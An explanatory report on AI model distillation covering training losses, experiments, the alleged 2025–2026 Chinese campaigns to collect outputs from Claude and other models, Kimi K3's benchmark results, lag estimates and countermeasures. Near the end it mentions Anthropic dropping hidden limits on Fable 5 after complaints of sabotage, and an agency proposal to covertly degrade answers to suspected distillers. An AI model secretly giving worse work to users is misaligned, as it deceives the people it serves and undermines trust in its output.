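The developer writes many prompts that call for the skills it wants, such as fixing faulty code. It collects the teacher's answers and throws out the bad ones, such as code that fails when run. It then adjusts the student's weights, a little at a time, to make the remaining answers more probable.

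A formula called the loss measures how far the student is from the teacher. A developer who can see all the teacher's probabilities uses this one:

L(full) = −Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log qₜ(v)

Here pₜ(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v at position t in the answer, and qₜ(v) is the student's probability for the same token. The loss is smallest when the two match. A customer who receives only text has to use a simpler loss, in which yₜ is the token the teacher actually wrote:

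L(text) = −Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ)

Suppose the answer so far is "Last year prices". The teacher gives "fell" a probability of 70 per cent, "dropped" 20 and "declined" 10, while the student gives them 50, 30 and 20. The full loss at this position is 0.89, and the lowest possible is 0.80. If the teacher writes "fell", the text loss is 0.69, and training pushes the student towards "fell" without showing it that "dropped" was also reasonable. Over many answers, the teacher would write "dropped" a fifth of the time, and the text loss would also average 0.89. The student can therefore learn the same probabilities from text, but it needs more examples.

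A developer can also use the teacher model to grade answers. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. DeepSeek could use the grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts, so it can in principle become better than its teacher.

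### What a student can learn

The clearest experiments used mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a model with 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. The first was distillation, which here meant training the Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. It then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition. The Qwen model solved 47 per cent when it was trained with a long course of reinforcement learning instead. R1 itself solved 79.8 per cent, so distillation brought the Qwen model close to R1's score.

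The result depended heavily on the model being trained. A much smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved only 28.9 per cent of the test problems after DeepSeek trained it on the same examples.

Later that month Niklas Muennighoff of Stanford University and colleagues showed that a capable model may need few examples to learn from another model's output. They trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions, along with reasoning that Google's Gemini had written out. After 26 minutes of training on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the model solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 8. Since 1,000 examples are too few to teach a model mathematics, it must already have had most of the ability it needed, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length before answering.

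In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team measured how much computing power distillation saves. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours to raise one of its small models from 55 to 67.6 per cent on the same competition. Distillation from a larger Qwen model raised it from the same starting score to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 chip-hours. But the team owned the larger model and could see the probability it gave to every possible next token. A company that collects text from a competitor's interface would probably save less.

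Competition mathematics makes distillation look more effective than it is on other tasks, because the problems are short and the answers are easy to check. A student learns less about facts that its developer's prompts didn't cover. It may also do worse on long jobs, where it makes mistakes the teacher would have avoided and has seen few examples of how to recover from them. If the supplier blocks requests for a skill, such as breaking into computers, the student gets few examples of it. The student's developer also learns little about how the supplier trained the teacher, so it has to get more answers from the supplier when a better teacher appears.

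### What the answers cost

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long, the answers would total about 32 billion tokens and cost about $800,000 at $25 per million tokens, a typical price for a top model. The table applies the same assumptions to each company, including Alibaba, which Anthropic accused in June.

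| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens in the answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | $7,500 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | $170,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | $650,000 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 57.6 billion | $1.4 million |

The actual bills could have been several times higher, because suppliers also charge for the text a customer sends, and programming tools send a lot of it. They could also have been lower if the companies used shared subscriptions instead of paying by the token. Either way, a large technology company could easily afford them.

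The student's basic training takes far more computing power. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens before any specialised training. The 32 billion tokens from Claude would add only 0.2 per cent to that. A rival therefore saves very little of the computing power it needs to build a model, but it avoids some of the expensive work of making that model good at programming or solving problems.

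### The accusations

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had got round its access limits and systematically collected its models' answers. On 23 February, Anthropic published findings that it had traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

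The White House followed in April with a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Kratsios wrote that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba. A Reuters report carried by Euronext says that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

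SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report from October 2026, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges for the four companies, but its figures for the individual companies add up to 45.35 million. The lower total probably comes from adding Alibaba's 28.8 million to Anthropic's rounded figure of 16 million for the other three.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named StepFun and Z.ai as well as the other four companies, and said the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

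China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory on 9 September. A spokesperson quoted in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) called the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry is right about the technique, since developers everywhere distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the technique's neutrality doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

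Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly reached it through false accounts and resellers. The Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google had supplied their models to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). Export law allowed this, but OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba in June because it suspected distillation.

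Anthropic's account is the most convincing part of the case because it gives specific numbers and methods. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's records, and it has an interest in the result because it competes with these companies and has long supported chip controls.

### Do the dates fit?

The security agencies were less careful. They said DeepSeek had distilled 12 American models "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025, but most of the 12 did not yet exist when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025.

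| Models on the agencies' DeepSeek list | First released |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | By May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

DeepSeek could have trained the original R1 on output from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not from the later models. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025. Even then, GPT-5 and two of the Claude models came out after the period when DeepSeek allegedly copied them.

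The list for Moonshot also has mistakes. It counts Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and "Nano Banana" as two models, when the second is a nickname for the first. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt. These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the lists very thoroughly, though they do not show that the campaigns never happened.

The agencies also said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale from 9 to 12 June 2026 and, because of the US government's order, not again until 1 July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so it had at most about 19 days to collect Fable 5's answers, train on them and test the result.

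Moonshot could have collected about 12 million exchanges in 19 days at the average rate of Alibaba's alleged campaign, which was about 640,000 a day. The Stanford experiment suggests that even a few thousand good examples can make a difference. But basic training of a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes months, so K3's must have been nearly finished before Fable 5 existed, and Fable 5 can only have influenced the last stage. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of copying older Claude and GPT models since mid-2025, which would have given it far more time.

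### Where Kimi K3 fell short

K3's results were much more uneven than one would expect from a simple copy of Fable 5, which would be a little worse at everything. In July The Decoder reported that users preferred K3's website code to any other model's, including Fable 5's, but that K3 did badly on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of questions written by expert mathematicians. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) placed K3 second to Fable 5 at preparing spreadsheets, presentations and similar office work. The test used private files, so Moonshot could not have trained K3 on the questions.

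The British and American government institutes that test AI models found a larger gap in hacking. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never turned one into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose. They also had K3 attack the simulated company network they had used to test closed models.

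| Test | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Website code (users' rating) | 1,679 | 1,631 for Fable 5 |
| Office work (rating) | 1,543 | 1,574 for Fable 5 |
| Hardest FrontierMath problems | About 39% | Close to 90% for the best |
| Full attacks on browser flaws | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average for the best |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 for the best |
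| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

K3 was still the best at hacking of the open-weight models the institutes had tested. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Distillation may explain K3's weakness in hacking, as The Decoder suggested. Anthropic and OpenAI block most requests for working attacks, so a company that trains a model on their models' answers sees very few of them. Distillation does not explain the weakness in mathematics, since no supplier refuses to solve equations. K3 may have lacked training on very long proofs, or Moonshot may have cared more about selling a programming tool.

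The gap in hacking did not last long. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new and better-defended networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Access to Mythos 5 was limited and Fable 5 had safeguards, so Moonshot probably could not have copied these skills in bulk and must have developed many of them itself.

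### How many months behind?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best American score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, as Epoch AI calculates, so a gap in points can be converted into a rough number of months:

gap in months = gap in points ÷ 14 × 12

When K3 appeared, it scored 158 and Fable 5 scored 163. At 14 points a year, that five-point gap is about four months of progress. SCSP's figures for earlier dates, which it estimated from a chart, show that the gap has not steadily narrowed.

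| Date | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 | The 14-point rate does not apply this early |
| January 2025 (R1) | About 3 | About 2.5 |
| November 2025 | About 9 | About 8 |
| July 2026 (K3) | 5 | About 4 |

These conversions are rough. Epoch AI estimates the lag more directly and finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, and never less than four. That minimum is inconsistent with the figure of two and a half months for R1.

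The gap has probably grown since July. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is 16 points above K3, a lag of 14 months by the formula. But American models gained 11 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, nearly twice the usual rate, so the formula now overstates the lag.

A better method is to estimate when an American model first reached K3's score of 158. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 152 in December 2025, and Fable 5 scored 163 in June 2026. If progress between them was steady, an American model would have reached 158 in about mid-March. By that estimate, K3 was four months behind when it came out and nearly eight months behind by the time of Fable 5.2. Newer Chinese models, such as K3.1 Pro, have presumably made up some of that gap.

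Other estimates made late in 2026 point in different directions:

- K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model on one index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).
- On the British hacking tests, K3.1 Pro was about four months behind Mythos 5, counting from one release to the other.
- Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, as Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports.

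The figures that look worst for China come from the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 8 December, all of the top ten models were American. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, against 65 for Fable 5.2. The gap had been 4 points in January, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

Part of that change comes from the test, whose latest version gives more weight to unpublished questions and long, complicated tasks. Its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. K3 scored 57 on the index in July, and nobody thinks the best Chinese model has become worse since. But Huxiu reports that the gap grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, because the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese one by only 1. A reasonable estimate of the Chinese lag at the end of 2026 is four to eight months, and probably nearer eight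 for long, complicated work.

### How much time did distillation save?

The time that distillation saves Chinese developers is how much further behind they would be without it. The gap between the two countries doesn't measure this, because it shows only how far behind they are with distillation.

Most of the catching up happened before the first documented large distillation campaigns. The gap between American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points to 3 between September 2023 and January 2025, while the American agencies date the campaigns from late 2024. Chinese companies may well have copied American models earlier without anyone noticing. But the gap widened during 2025, while the alleged copying increased. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, accepts that such figures cannot be used to separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

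DeepSeek and Moonshot certainly did a good deal of engineering themselves. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes R1's efficiency mainly to DeepSeek's new approach to reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot developed its own way of dividing a job among a "swarm" of AI agents. Anthropic's figures support his view of DeepSeek, which accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February. That is still 150,000 examples, far more than the Stanford team used.

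MiniMax redirected half its requests to the new model within a day, which suggests that it expected the answers to improve its own model. The Qwen experiment shows that distillation can replace a lot of reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer needs four months to make a newly trained model good at programming and problem-solving. Distillation would save two months per model if it halved that work, and four if it replaced the work entirely.

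Epoch's record gives a looser estimate of the time distillation saves. Chinese developers' lag has averaged seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14. If distillation keeps the lag at four months and it would otherwise be seven, distillation saves them three months. If it would otherwise be 14, distillation saves them ten. A saving of ten months seems unlikely, because the longest lag probably dates from 2023, when most of these companies had just started building large models.

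Distillation has therefore probably saved the leading Chinese developers two to six months, mostly in programming and reasoning. Forecasts offer weak evidence of a similar saving for K3. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected China to match Fable 5 until early 2027, so K3 arrived about half a year early. But the analysts may simply have underestimated Moonshot.

A saving of a few months is much less than the two years that the Soviet Union gained from British jet engines, but it matters more in AI because the whole gap is only four to eight months. To keep saving time, a rival has to copy each new generation of models. A company that relies on copying cannot start until the better model is on sale, so it will always be at least a few weeks behind on the skills it copies.

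American developers may also be widening their lead for reasons unrelated to copying. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has at least 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. American companies also use their newest models for their own research, often before anyone else can buy them.

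Chinese models have lost much of their price advantage. Huxiu reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task on the Intelligence Index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 15 points higher and costs $1.01. Distillation can make a model cheaper to develop, but a model with trillions of weights is still expensive to run.

### Could suppliers stop it?

A supplier can't easily spot distillation by looking at one account. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges, spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, average about 26 per account per day, which a programmer might send in a morning. Anthropic therefore looks for large groups of accounts that send very similar prompts about the same narrow skill. These prompts are harder to detect when a reseller mixes them with ordinary requests, as Anthropic found in one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

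Sharing information should help, because a company that spreads its requests across several suppliers looks less suspicious to each. The American agencies recommended it in September, and the White House had already promised to tell AI companies about known attempts, according to ASIS International. It is probably the cheapest of the proposals and does little harm to honest customers.

Better identity checks would make false accounts more expensive. The Atlantic Council wants suppliers and their resellers to find out who ultimately owns each business customer, which would catch a Singapore subsidiary of a restricted Chinese company. However, a developer can get a model's answers without a suspicious account by buying conversations that other people have had with it, as Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The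 supplier sees only ordinary use by a real customer.

The agencies also advised suppliers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the student model learns less. This is riskier, because a supplier that suspects the wrong customer would secretly give an honest programmer worse code. Anthropic had dropped hidden limits on Fable 5 three months earlier, after researchers complained of sabotage. Developers who check answers before training on them would also notice some of the changes.

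Suppliers can make a model harder to copy by showing customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. That would have made the Stanford experiment much harder, because the student model learned from reasoning that Gemini had written out. But customers use the full reasoning to check a model's work, and rivals can try to get around the restriction. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind answers it had already given.

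Osmonbekov (2026) reports that existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions in July and said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, but he did not explain what the watermarks were. Some possible signs of distillation are ambiguous. A model that calls itself Claude may have been trained on Claude's answers, or it may have picked up the name from the many AI conversations on the internet.

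Fedasiuk supports sanctions against companies that commit large-scale fraud but opposes a ban on distillation. He argues that nobody could enforce a ban, because any customer can turn the answers it has paid for into training data. This distinction seems right, and it would let American companies keep distilling models lawfully. But sanctions would hurt a company with a large foreign business, such as Alibaba, more than one that gives its weights away. China has also threatened to retaliate. Fedasiuk expects that ending the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

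Training a model like V3 on all 32 billion tokens would take about 0.2 per cent of the computing power that its basic training took, so a shortage of chips would not prevent it. Chips matter much more for the basic training itself, for reinforcement learning and for serving the finished model to customers. Anthropic's argument that distillation makes chip controls more important, because copying at scale requires advanced chips, is therefore only partly true. A company that has already collected the answers can keep them and train its next model on them, even if every supplier closes the company's accounts.
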